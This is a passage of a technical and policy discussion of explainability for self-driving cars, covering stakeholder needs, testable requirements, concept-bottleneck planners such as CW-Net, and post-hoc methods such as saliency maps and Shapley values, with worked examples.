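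Liu, Bairy and colleagues (2026), in *Stakeholder-Oriented Explainability Requirements for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, build on IEEE 7001 but find it too generic for driving. They classify the people involved, analyse why each group wants explanations and in what form, and rate those needs. They also note that needs change between development, validation and the period after launch, and that faster release cycles bring in new people. They checked their results in interviews with experts from industry and universities, who are better placed to judge what an engineer needs than what a nervous passenger does.

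The table below sets out a possible starting point for seven audiences. The safety driver is a company employee who sits in a test vehicle and takes over if necessary.

| Audience | Main question | Content | Timing | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Am I safe, and what happens next? | One purpose and one cause that she can see | Soon after a surprising manoeuvre, otherwise on request | Correct, may be incomplete |
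| Safety driver | Do I have to take over? | The next manoeuvre, and a warning if the system is near its limits | Before the manoeuvre, with reasons afterwards | Must match the planner's current plan |
| Remote operator | What is it waiting for, and can it go? | Camera image, labels, confidence, proposed next move | As soon as a stationary vehicle asks for help | Correct, and includes everything that is holding the vehicle back |
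| Engineer | Why did it do this rather than what we intended, and where else will it? | Inputs, outputs of each stage, related training data | Within days | Correct and complete enough to predict the effect of a fix |
| Approval authority | When will it do this, and what stops it when it shouldn't? | General account of what the driving depends on, with test results | Before approval and after significant updates | Checked on many scenes, with an error rate |
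| Investigator | What happened, in what order, and what would have prevented it? | Time-stamped record, software version, means of replaying the event | Recorded at the time, analysed over weeks or months | Unaltered record, with any interpretation kept separate |
| Other road users | What will it do next? | Indicators, brake lights, clear positioning; an account of events after an injury | Before the manoeuvre | Signals must match what the vehicle then does |

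The engineer's row includes training data because she has to find out where else the fault will appear. Sheh and Monteath separate explanations of how a model used its inputs from explanations of how training produced the model. A picture that highlights the plastic bag is the first kind. It shows her what the taxi reacted to, but not that the training data contained hundreds of pedestrians in white coats and hardly any bags. She would need to know that to decide what data to collect next.

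The authority's question comes partly from nuclear robotics. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a hypothetical rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste. Its operator asks why it went to one waypoint instead of another. An inspector asks why it can't go to a forbidden spot, and the rover's software tests the instruction without carrying it out and reports which rule blocks it. A car's equivalent question would be "why can't you change lanes across a solid line?" This works for the rover because its top-level decisions follow written plans and logical rules. If a neural network does the planning, there may be no rule to report, and the authority will have to settle for tests of how often the car crosses solid lines.

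Other road users need the least explanation. A cyclist in the left lane needs the car's indicator to come on early enough for her to brake. Knowing that the manoeuvre saves time does not help her.

### Two seconds at 100 km/h

Timing decides what a safety driver can use. Suppose that the message "The car ahead is slowing to turn right" appears on the dashboard. It has eight words, and at four words a second, it takes two seconds to read. A car at 100 km/h covers 27.8 metres every second, so it travels

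27.8 m/s × 2 s ≈ 56 metres

while the driver reads. If she then needs another second to react and brakes at 7 m/s², she needs about 28 metres to react and 55 metres to stop. That is 83 metres without the message and 139 metres with it. If the hazard is 100 metres away, she can stop in time by ignoring the message. If she reads it first, she will still be doing more than 80 km/h when she gets there.

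The calculation pessimistically assumes that the driver does nothing else while reading, but few authorities would want to approve a display that is safe only if drivers ignore it. A tone, a flashing symbol or a vibrating seat can tell her to act, and the reasons can come later. Luckcuck and colleagues also suggest giving less detail in emergencies. Explanations that take time to absorb belong in training, in a briefing before the drive, or in a review after it.

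The distance a vehicle travels while someone reads an explanation differs between readers. At 40 km/h, the taxi travels 22 metres during two seconds of reading, but it travels no distance if it is stationary while a remote operator reads.

Passengers are limited more by attention than by distance. In *When2Talk* (2026), 41 people compared getting in-car messages immediately, later or not at all. They explained their preferences by citing how serious the event was, what the passenger was doing, whether the information would still be useful later, and what silence might mean. They were all aged 19 to 30 and most had never been in an automated vehicle, so their preferences may not be typical, but the considerations are still sensible to design for. Silence probably means that all is well after a routine lane change, but after hard braking it may suggest that something has broken. *Explainability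 in Automated Driving*, which draws on field observations in instrumented vehicles, similarly proposes adapting explanations to the user's expertise and the urgency of the situation.

### Writing a requirement that somebody can test

Knowing the audience doesn't guarantee a usable requirement. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) watched eight practitioners at Daimler Truck try to write explainability requirements for a real product, a system that detects cyclists and pedestrians alongside a truck. The practitioners used nine standard techniques, three each for collecting requirements, writing them down and checking them, and explained their thinking as they worked.

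They had trouble from the start because they didn't agree on what an explanation was. In brainstorming sessions, they drifted towards familiar topics such as performance and safety, which are easier to measure. The requirements they wrote down overlapped with fairness and accountability, and nobody was sure how to test them. When they checked the requirements, they often discussed whether one was clearly worded rather than whether the explanation would help anybody. Comparing the requirements with the law didn't settle much, since the legal terms were abstract and no lawyer was present.

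These early results come from eight engineers and researchers at one company, so they don't show how common the problems are, only how an idea that is unclear at the beginning stays unclear to the end. An authority that demands "explainability" without defining it can expect its applicants to be unclear about it too.

A typical vague requirement might read:

> The system shall provide operators with clear and understandable explanations of its decisions.

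It leaves open which operators and decisions it covers, when the explanation has to arrive, and whether it has to be true. A testable version would deal with one audience in one situation, such as a remote operator whose taxi has stopped and asked for help:

1. **Content.** The display shows a live camera image and marks every object that the planner is waiting for, with its label and confidence. It also shows what the taxi will do if the operator approves.
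2. **Timing.** All of this appears within one second of the request.
3. **Faithfulness.** Testers take 60 recorded stops, remove all the marked objects from each and run the planner again. It must plan to move off every time. When testers put back any one marked object, it must plan to wait.
4. **Usefulness.** Twenty trained operators each handle 30 stops that they haven't seen before. In half of them the road is safe, and in the other half there is a person or a real obstacle. Operators must release the taxi within ten seconds in at least 90 per cent of the safe cases, and never in the dangerous ones.

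The numbers are only examples, but an authority can use them to calculate which error rates the tests would rule out. If the planner completes all 60 stops without a failure, the authority can be 95 per cent confident that it would stay put in fewer than about 5 per cent of similar cases after the marked objects had gone. The operators together face 300 dangerous cases, so a perfect score would show with the same confidence that the true rate of wrong releases is below about 1 per cent, provided that their decisions are independent. Demonstrating a lower rate would require more cases.

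The third part also needs an exception. Two parked cars may block the road together when neither would alone, and putting only one back wouldn't make the taxi wait. The company should be able to mark them as a pair, and the testers would then put both back at the same time.

Finally, operators might pass the fourth part just by looking at the camera image, since most people can recognise a plastic bag. The testers should repeat it with different operators and hide the labels and confidence figures. If the second group does equally well, the explanation isn't helping, and the authority could require a good camera instead.

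## Building a driving model that can be understood

A company has to produce an explanation before testers can check it by removing the objects it mentions and running the planner again. The company can probe a finished model from the outside, or it can build a model whose workings people can read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known advocate of the second approach.

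### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects that an explanation of a black-box model is usually a second model that imitates it. If the second model matched the black box everywhere, nobody would need the black box. Since it doesn't, it explains some decisions wrongly (one in ten if the models agree 90 per cent of the time), and the reader can't tell which.

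Even close agreement between two models isn't enough, because they can reach the same answers for different reasons. Suppose the taxi brakes for pedestrians, and most pedestrians in the test scenes are on marked crossings. A second model that brakes for painted stripes would match the taxi in almost every test scene. An engineer who relied on the second model to understand the taxi would wrongly expect the taxi to have trouble where the paint has worn away.

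Many engineers accept these problems because they think a readable model would be less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off always exists. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 factors. A machine-learning method called CORELS produced three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that were about as accurate on data from a Florida county. In a project on failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms her team tried differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. The team gained much more by reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them.

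She also offers a technical reason to expect accurate, interpretable models in many fields. Let *L*(*f*) be the error of a model *f* on the available data, and let *f*\* be the best model anyone has found. The Rashomon set contains every model that is nearly as good:

*R* = { *f* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + *ε* }

Here *ε* is the extra error that people will tolerate. A limited amount of data isn't enough to identify a single best model, so this set is often large. If it is large and its members make varied predictions, it probably includes some that a simple model can approximate closely, in which case the simple model would be in the set too.

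Rudin presents this as a theory, and she warns that the simple model may be hard to find even if it exists. She had not come across a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, but her experience was in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. Driving differs from these fields in its data and in how much extra error is tolerable.

### Camera images and rare errors

The data in the COMPAS example came as a table, with columns that people already understood, such as age and number of previous offences. A camera frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels contains about 6.2 million colour values, and none of them means anything by itself. A rule such as "Brake if pixel 48,211 is brighter than 140" is short, but nobody could understand it. Rudin accepts that this kind of simplicity is useless for images and that interpretability is harder to define for them.

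Her solution is a network that compares parts of a new image with parts of images from its training data. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of particular sparrows. The network uses these comparisons to compute its classification, and she reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. In the taxi, such a network might match the plastic bag to a pedestrian's white coat. This would give the engineer a useful clue, but she might still wonder why the network matched the two, because it also learns what counts as similar.

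Another way to make an image model easier to understand is to add a concept bottleneck, a layer of human-named concepts through which the decision must pass. Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025) tried one on raw driving video in *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction*. They took 1,568 clips and trained networks to predict which of seven manoeuvres the human driver was about to make. With the bottleneck, a network first scored 17 statements, such as "a left turn coming ahead", then predicted the manoeuvre from those scores alone.

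| Video network | Manoeuvre accuracy without bottleneck | With bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| I3D | 74.8% | 74.1% |
| VideoMAE | 72.5% | 67.0% |
| MViTv2 | 64.0% | 63.3% |

The researchers set aside a tenth of the clips for testing, or about 157, so the gap is about one clip for I3D and MViTv2 and about nine for VideoMAE. An extra component that merges similar features raised MViTv2 with the bottleneck to 69.7 per cent, above its score without the bottleneck. These results fit Rudin's view that readable models needn't be less accurate. However, the networks got the statements themselves right only 24 to 31 per cent of the time. On a measure that gives partial credit, they scored 42 to 49 out of 100.

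Predicting one of seven manoeuvres is also much easier than driving. In driving, *ε* has to be tiny, because serious-injury crashes are rare even among human drivers. Two planners with nearly the same average score could differ in the rare scenes that cause those crashes. Fewer models are therefore acceptable than in Rudin's examples, and it is harder to show that a given model is one of them. Her point about correcting mistakes probably applies more strongly to driving, since a developer who can read a planner may find a dangerous fault before it has caused enough crashes to show up in the statistics.

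### Making part of the system readable

Developers can also make only part of a driving system readable, such as the object list in a modular system. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (Ye, Lv and colleagues, 2026) mentions three designs that add readable parts to learned systems.

InterFuser produces intermediate features that a human inspector can interpret. A 2019 planner by Zeng and colleagues produces a cost map, which assigns a penalty to each place on the road at each future moment. The planner prefers paths with a low total penalty. An engineer could see on the map that the network assigned a high penalty to the bag's location, but not why.

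PlanT plans over objects instead of pixels. Testers can delete one object from its input and run it again, which is much easier than erasing it convincingly from several camera views. But here readability does reduce accuracy, because the planner can't respond to anything missing from the object list. If the list records a police officer as "pedestrian" and leaves out her hand signal, the planner has no information that she is waving the taxi through.

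Ye and colleagues trained a planner with penalties for breaking any of six driving rules, which cover collisions, lane boundaries, speed limits, the car's physical limits, comfort and progress. Like Alpamayo's action expert, the planner refines random noise into a path. They tested it on nuPlan, a simulation benchmark based on recorded driving. On the hardest scenes, its overall score rose from 68.9 to 70.6, and its collision score rose from 87.0 to 92.1. On a broader set, its collision score also improved, but its overall score fell from 82.7 to 81.4 because the car made less progress.

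The rules improved safety but didn't make the planner easy to understand. To explain its paths, Ye and colleagues added a small network that estimates each rule's influence on the path. This network doesn't affect the path itself. It approximates a slower calculation of how much a slight change to the path would reduce each kind of violation, and the two agree on the most influential rule in only about 71 per cent of frames. Despite the paper's title, this is closer to a post-hoc explanation than to an interpretable planner.

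### Traffic law as software

Companies have also begun marketing explicit traffic rules as a solution. In May 2026 Ignite, a software venture of the car-parts supplier Forvia Hella, announced a partnership with Oxford Semantic Technologies, which Samsung owns. *Ignite & Oxford launch AI tool for AV safety compliance* (Tarre, 2026) describes their product as simulation software that links traffic laws to driving decisions. Ignite's technology chief, Felix Kortmann, told Computer Weekly that translating laws into machine-readable rules lets manufacturers produce "deterministic evidence" of safe and lawful behaviour for European type approval. *Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving* (Larkin, 2026), a promotional trade article, goes further and promises evidence of why a vehicle made each decision.

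Most of the praise for this product comes from people with a commercial interest. In the opinion article *Self-driving cars aren't the challenge*, Horrocks (2026) argues for using knowledge-based AI alongside machine learning for perception. He is also one of the three Oxford professors whose research led to Oxford Semantic Technologies, according to the company's *RDFox Mantix*. The idea also has non-commercial supporters, including Grabowski and Wang, of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and a Fraunhofer institute. They built a model with explicit traffic rules so that people can trace the decisions derived from them.

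Written rules make one step of the reasoning easy to follow. If the facts are "pedestrian in lane" and the rule is "stop for pedestrians in the lane", anyone can see why the software concluded that the taxi should stop. In the plastic bag case, the software would reason correctly from a false fact. The record explains the driving only if the rules choose the path. If a neural network chooses the path and the rules only check it afterwards, the record shows whether the manoeuvre was lawful, but not why the network chose it. An authority should ask a supplier whether its rules choose the path, can veto it or only grade it.

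### How the Concept-Wrapper Network chooses a path

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) puts a concept bottleneck inside the planner of a real car. Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional first described it in the preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024). *Nature* published the finished paper in September 2026.

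The method starts with a trained planner that considers several candidate paths and gives each one a reward. It has three parts:

1. **The frozen planner.** For each candidate path *i*, the planner turns the scene and the path into a long list of numbers, *z*ᵢ. Kenny and colleagues freeze this part, so further training doesn't change it.
2. **The concept classifier.** A new network, *g*, turns *z*ᵢ into scores for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist".
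3. **The new reward layer.** The original planner calculated a reward directly from *z*ᵢ. A new layer, *r*, replaces that step and receives only the concept scores. The researchers train the system to imitate the original planner's decisions.

The car then follows the path with the highest reward:

chosen path = argmaxᵢ *r*(*g*(*z*ᵢ))

In an invented example, a car is choosing between driving on, slowing down and stopping. It uses three concepts, with scores from 0 to 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, the reward is a weighted sum:

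reward = 3 × "normal speed" − 5 × "approaching stopped vehicle" − 8 × "close to cyclist"

| Candidate path | Normal speed | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to cyclist | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.05 | −1.05 |
| Slow down | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| Stop | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.65 |

The car stops because the stopping path has the highest reward. To test whether the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" was responsible, an engineer can set it to zero for all three paths. The rewards become 2.45, 1.10 and −0.40, and the car drives on, so the supposed stopped vehicle was what caused the car to stop.

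The reason for stopping appears mainly in the scores for the path the car rejected. "Approaching stopped vehicle" scored 0.70 for driving on but only 0.05 for stopping. A display that listed only the concepts for the chosen path would not show this reason, so designers need to compare the chosen path with the alternative the reader has in mind.

Now suppose there is a cyclist just ahead instead of a stopped vehicle. If the classifier detects her, "close to cyclist" might be 0.90 for driving on, 0.50 for slowing down and 0.10 for stopping. The rewards are then −4.35, −2.50 and −0.80, and the car stops. If the classifier misses her and the score stays at 0.05 for all three actions, driving on has the highest reward, 2.45. Because the reward layer has no other information about the scene, a missed concept affects the driving as well as the explanation.

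### The cone, the parked vehicle and the cyclist

The researchers tried CW-Net in a Motional test car with an experienced safety driver. Tomov (2026), who works for Motional and is one of the CW-Net paper's senior authors, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that they collected data on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas. The car ran an earlier, experimental planner with "notable gaps", so there were faults for the explanations to reveal.

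In the first test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display indicated that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle, although there was none. Tomov calls this a hallucination based on the planner's training data.

Removing the cone was enough to show that the driver's theory was wrong, and anybody could have done that without CW-Net. The display added another theory to investigate. It showed "approaching stopped vehicle", so an engineer can search the training data for similar places where cars had stopped.

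The test with a parked vehicle used a different version of the method, in which the concept classifier ran in parallel with the planner as a post-hoc explanation, so the decision didn't have to pass through the concepts. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that explanations from this version may be less faithful. The test can help show how a driver responds to such explanations, but it isn't evidence that a car works safely when the concepts control its path.

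The cyclist test revealed the most serious fault. The car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver thought the planner had taken the cyclist into account, but CW-Net's explanations suggested it had not. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency braking procedure stopped the car when it got too close. Tomov reports that the driver became more cautious around the cyclist after seeing the display, and that later analysis proved him right.

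The car would have passed a purely behavioural test, because it stopped for the cyclist every time. But it stopped only because of the backup emergency brake, so it had lost one of its two layers of protection without anyone noticing. If the brake had failed, the planner would have driven into the cyclist. An authority that approves a system partly because it has a backup should therefore find out how often the backup intervenes because the planner has failed.

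These tests show that explanations can change what a safety driver expects and does. They involved one experienced driver and a few situations in which the planner had a fault, so they can't show how often such explanations would help or mislead on ordinary roads.

### Scores for driving, concepts and predictions

Wrapping the planner seems to have had little effect on how well it drove. Kenny and colleagues tested CW-Net on nuPlan, and Tomov puts the difference in driving performance between it and leading planners at less than 1 per cent. This is better evidence for Rudin's view than the results on predicting manoeuvres, because the concepts were part of a planner that controlled a vehicle. The figure is an average, so differences could be larger in rare scenes.

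The concept classifier did much worse, with an F1 score of 0.31 in the preprint. F1 combines the share of the classifier's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. For example, a classifier that reports 100 cyclists, 31 of them correctly, when there are 100 to find has an F1 of 0.31. Rare concepts can lower an average like this, and some concepts may be much more reliable than others. For bicycles, however, the score was 0.00, meaning that the classifier essentially never detected them correctly.

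If the classifier never detects bicycles, "close to cyclist" will be missing from the display in the cyclist test whether or not the planner has taken the cyclist into account. The failure to detect bicycles may originate in the planner. The classifier gets its information from the frozen planner, so if the planner didn't represent cyclists, no classifier could have found them there. MIT News reports that the planner wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist. The later analysis of the planner's path established this, since the missing label couldn't do so by itself.

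The published version of CW-Net used 130 million training examples. MIT News reports that this much data lets the model identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings, but gives no accuracy figure. An authority would need a figure for each concept that matters in the operational design domain (ODD), since a model with good average accuracy could still fail to detect bicycles.

The researchers also ran online studies with non-experts. The preprint reports one with 120 participants, in which the average scores favoured the explanations by 5.46 to 3.37. For the *Nature* version, MIT News describes larger studies using real driving situations from Las Vegas, in which explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do.

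These results are better than a finding that people like an explanation or trust the car more, because a person who can predict a car's mistakes has a more accurate mental model of it. But participants in an online study aren't driving or in danger, so someone who predicts correctly at a desk may still be too slow to take over at 100 km/h.

### What "faithful" covers

Eoin Kenny, the paper's first author, told MIT News that CW-Net is "causally faithful in how it makes decisions". In the main version, this is true of the last step, because the reward layer receives only the concept scores and nothing else about the scene can affect its choice between the candidate paths. An engineer can change a score and see exactly how the choice changes. A company that shows a separately written explanation can't offer this guarantee.

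The guarantee doesn't cover what the scores mean, so a network can make good decisions through a bottleneck whose labels are meaningless. In one trial of their video experiment, Karuppasamy and colleagues gave no weight during training to getting the 17 statements right. The network still predicted 72.1 per cent of manoeuvres correctly from its 17 scores, but its accuracy on the statements was zero. When they gave the statements a moderate weight, statement accuracy rose to 28.3 per cent, while manoeuvre accuracy hardly changed, at 73.2 per cent.

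Researchers call a milder form of this problem leakage. A score of 0.62 for "close to cyclist" contains more information than a yes or no. During training, a network may learn to use the difference between 0.62 and 0.64 to encode something unrelated, such as the width of the road. The last layer then uses that information, but the display still shows the cyclist as the reason for the decision.

There is some reason to suspect leakage in CW-Net, meaning that its concept scores contain useful information that the concepts' names don't describe. In the preprint, the concepts matched human labels poorly, yet the car drove almost as well as before when it chose its path using only those concepts. This could also be because the concepts that matter most for driving are the accurate ones, or because the candidate paths are usually so similar that a poor choice makes little difference.

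Testers could investigate this in two ways:

- **Round the scores.** They replace every concept score with 0 or 1 and run the car through the same scenes again. If it now drives much worse, it was relying on more than whether each concept was present.
- **Change the scene.** They add a cyclist, remove her, and then change things that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the road. "Close to cyclist" should respond to the cyclist and nothing else.

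The cone test raises the same question. The label "approaching stopped vehicle" may mean that the planner wrongly represented a vehicle there. It may also mean that the place looked like somewhere cars usually stop, and that the classifier had learned to apply the label to such places. The engineer would look for a perception fault in the first case and for a bias in the training data in the second.

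The guarantee also covers only the planner. In the cyclist test, the emergency procedure stopped the car, so a faithful account of the planner's decision would have been "drive on". A passenger who asks why the car stopped is asking about the whole vehicle. If the company answers using only the planner's concepts, it could give her a correct account of a decision that the car didn't carry out.

CW-Net's explanations describe the wrapped planner, which chooses paths in a new way and can disagree with the original planner. The frozen part does stay the same, consistent with MIT News's statement that the method works without altering the original model. But if a company drives with the original planner and shows passengers the concepts from the wrapped one, it is again explaining one model with another, which is what Rudin objects to. An authority should check that the planner producing the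 explanations is also the one driving the car.

### Do concepts help people decide?

CW-Net's studies tested whether concepts help people predict what a car will do. A remote operator, however, has to decide whether the software is right. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, studied this kind of decision with 705 participants, though not in driving. Some had to tell fraudulent emails from legitimate ones, and others two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, of which the AI got eight right and two wrong.

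Participants got no help, the AI's answer alone, the answer with six concepts, or the answer with six concepts they could change. In the last case, a participant who thought the AI had missed a bird's striped chest could switch that concept on and see whether the answer changed.

| Support | Correct on emails | Correct on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| AI's answer alone | 81% | 79% |
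| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people can change | 83% | 83% |

Neither study found the concepts significantly better overall than the answer alone. They did help in one important situation, when the AI misjudged an email. People who saw the concepts were then right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only the answer. The same benefit didn't appear clearly for birds.

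About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did so. Excluding them raised that group's accuracy on birds to 86 per cent, significantly above the 79 per cent for people shown only the answer. People who use a tool may be more careful, although excluding the same kind of people made no difference in the email study. Those who did change concepts were usually right to do so. On birds, they changed 33 per cent of the wrong concepts and only 5 per cent of the correct ones.

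Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts are most likely to help when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to recognise, and people actively use them. Only some of these conditions hold for the taxi's remote operator. "Pedestrian" is an easy concept to check against a camera image, but the image alone may be all she needs. Concepts might be more useful to her at night or when the object is partly hidden. A safety driver at speed has no time to change anything on a screen. An engineer has time and a difficult question to answer, so she would probably benefit most from concepts she can switch on and off.

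### Asking for an interpretable alternative

Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. This rule would be hard to enforce for driving, because showing that two planners have equally few serious crashes could require driving many millions of miles with each. A company could also keep its black box by making little effort to find an alternative.

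Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. An authority could adapt this to driving without settling the general dispute about accuracy. It could ask a taxi company to build a wrapped version of its planner, or one that plans over objects, and to supply:

1. the driving scores of both versions, broken down by type of scene
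2. the classifier's accuracy on each concept that matters in the ODD
3. the results of changing the concept scores and of changing the scenes
4. a log of which component ordered each stop in the tests, including any backup

For cyclists, the second item needs a few hundred varied scenes, as the test of remote operators did. Some scenes must have no cyclist, because otherwise a classifier that reported a cyclist in every scene would pass.

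If the readable version drives equally well in these tests, the company should have to explain why it wants to use the other one. If it drives worse, the scores for each type of scene show where, and the authority can weigh that loss against the intended use of the explanations. The company could also keep the wrapped version as a development tool, but its engineers would then have to confirm that any fault it revealed also exists in the planner that drives the taxi.

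## Explaining a trained model from the outside

A company that has already trained its planner may not want to rebuild it around readable concepts. It can instead use a post-hoc method to study how the planner's output depends on its input, without changing the planner. The main methods explain different aspects of the taxi's stop for the plastic bag.

| Method | Question it can answer | Possible result for the taxi |
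|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Which parts of the image is the output most sensitive to? | The outline of the bag lights up |
| Attention map | Which parts of the image did the network weight most heavily? | The bag and the kerb light up |
| Shapley values | How much did each input contribute to the output? | Shape 0.5, movement 0.4 |
| Counterfactual image | What change to the scene would change the decision? | Without the bag, the taxi drives on |
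| Simpler stand-in model | What rule roughly describes the behaviour? | "Brakes for pale objects within 20 metres" |

A company can therefore apply a method correctly and still give somebody an explanation that doesn't answer their question. For example, a heat map of one camera frame gives an approval authority almost no information about how often the taxi will stop for bags.

### Saliency and attention maps

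A saliency map colours an image according to how much each part matters to the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient. If *S*(*x*) is the braking score for image *x*, the map shows ∂*S*/∂*x*, the rate at which the score changes with each pixel's brightness.

A gradient map can miss a decisive object. If the network already gives "pedestrian" a score close to the maximum, small changes to the pedestrian's coat hardly affect that score, so the gradient there is close to zero. A variant called integrated gradients addresses this by adding up the gradients as the image fades in from a blank one. Another variant, Grad-CAM, uses the coarser features in one of the network's last layers and highlights a blurry patch.

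Attention maps come from networks that calculate weights for different parts of an image as they run. Kim and Canny (2017) gave an early demonstration in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, using a network that predicted steering from a front camera. The network divided each image into a grid of 10 by 20 cells, gave each cell a weight, and multiplied the cell's features by that weight before using them to steer.

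A high weight didn't mean that the steering depended on the cell. The network also gave weight to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. Kim and Canny therefore added a step they called causal filtering. They grouped the highlighted cells into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time, and kept only the blobs that affected the steering. In two sets of recordings, 62 and 58 per cent of the blobs were removed as spurious. Most of the footage showed highway driving in clear daylight, so the share could be quite different in a city.

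Attention doesn't always produce useful maps either. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reports that adding ordinary attention to ChauffeurNet, a driving network, produced vague maps that made the network no easier to interpret.

Even an accurate map shows only where in the image the network responded. If the bag lights up, the network may have taken it for a pedestrian, for debris or for something it couldn't identify. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026), a study from the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO, describes other ways maps can mislead. A feature inside the network may respond to the weather or lighting, which affect the whole image, or to the car's own speed, which isn't in the image. In one planner in the study, the network's structure produced strong highlights in the middle of the picture that could hide the real signal.

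### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. To explain a model, researchers treat its inputs as the players and its output as the payoff. The value for input *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, including the empty group. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the inputs in *S* are present. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. The second is the change in the output when *i* is added to *S*.

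Suppose the taxi's planner produces a braking score between 0 and 1 from two inputs: the bag's pale shape (A) and its movement across the lane (B). An engineer runs the planner with each combination and gets

*v*(none) = 0, *v*(A) = 0.2, *v*(B) = 0.1, *v*(A and B) = 0.9

With two inputs there are two possible orders, so each first bracket is ½:

*φ*(A) = ½ × (0.2 − 0) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5

*φ*(B) = ½ × (0.1 − 0) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.4

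The two values add up to 0.9, the whole score. This always happens when the score without any inputs is zero, and otherwise the values add up to the difference between the two scores. It makes the result look like a complete account of the decision, but it hides how far the inputs act together. A very different planner could have the same Shapley values:

| Inputs present | First planner | Second planner |
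|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Shape only | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Movement only | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Shapley values (shape, movement)** | **0.5, 0.4** | **0.5, 0.4** |

In the first planner, 0.6 of the 0.9 appears only when both inputs are present, whereas in the second the inputs' contributions add up. If the taxi brakes hard whenever the score exceeds 0.3, an engineer can fix the first planner by making it ignore the movement, which lowers the score to 0.2. The same change to the second planner leaves a score of 0.5, so the taxi still brakes hard. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025), which uses Shapley values to analyse neural networks, describes the values as faithfully representing each input's proportional impact. That description is too strong, because the impact of the movement in the first planner depends on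 whether the shape is present. A company that reports Shapley values should also report the scores for the important combinations of inputs.

Combinations of inputs matter in real planners too. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) describe a small end-to-end planner they built in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. It receives one camera image, the intended route and the car's recent motion. They ran 9,000 images with three routes and two motion histories, and measured how much each input changed the features inside the network. The image alone accounted for 14 per cent of the variation, the route for 26 per cent, the motion for 24 per cent, and combinations of inputs for the remaining 35 per cent or so.

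Calculating exact Shapley values quickly becomes impractical as the number of objects grows. Twenty objects in a scene form about a million groups, so a planner that runs ten times a second would need about 29 hours to run once for each group and explain a single frame. SHAP, the usual software method, estimates the values from a sample of groups (*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

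The engineer also has to decide what counts as one input and how to remove it. She could treat the bag as one input or as 400 pixels, and could paint it grey, blur it or fill in the road behind it. Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026), in *MotionBench-XAI*, compared such choices on data that vary over space and time, including recordings of people walking. How they grouped the inputs mattered more than how they replaced the removed ones. None of their data came from driving, but camera video also varies over space and time, so two companies could report different Shapley values for the same stop without either making a mistake.

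The choice of payoff also changes what the values measure. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) applies the formula to the road users around a car, with the accuracy of a predicted path as the payoff. A cyclist with a high value improves the prediction, but she may not be the road user who changes it most. Some road users make the prediction worse.

### Counterfactual images

Counterfactual images show what a car would have done if the scene had been different, which people naturally want to know. Gagvani and colleagues generated these images automatically for their planner. One model detected the objects in a frame, a second wrote a plausible instruction, such as adding a pedestrian at a visible crossing, and a third edited the picture. They kept the route and the recent motion the same. In one example, turning a green light red changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop. In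 another, adding a stop sign made the planned path shorter.

The search can also run in reverse, with the user picking the outcome and the software looking for a realistic image, close to the original, that produces it. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) do this for image classifiers in *CounterFlow*, a project with staff from the carmaker Stellantis, using much less computing than older generators needed. They tested the method on standard image benchmarks. A planner that produces paths would be harder to handle than a classifier that chooses among labels. For driving, Kuznietsov and colleagues describe a generator by Zemni and colleagues that makes small changes to individual objects in a scene until an end-to-end model decides differently. If the taxi drives on once the bag is slightly darker, the engineer learns that the bag's shade affected the decision, which a heat map wouldn't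 have shown her.

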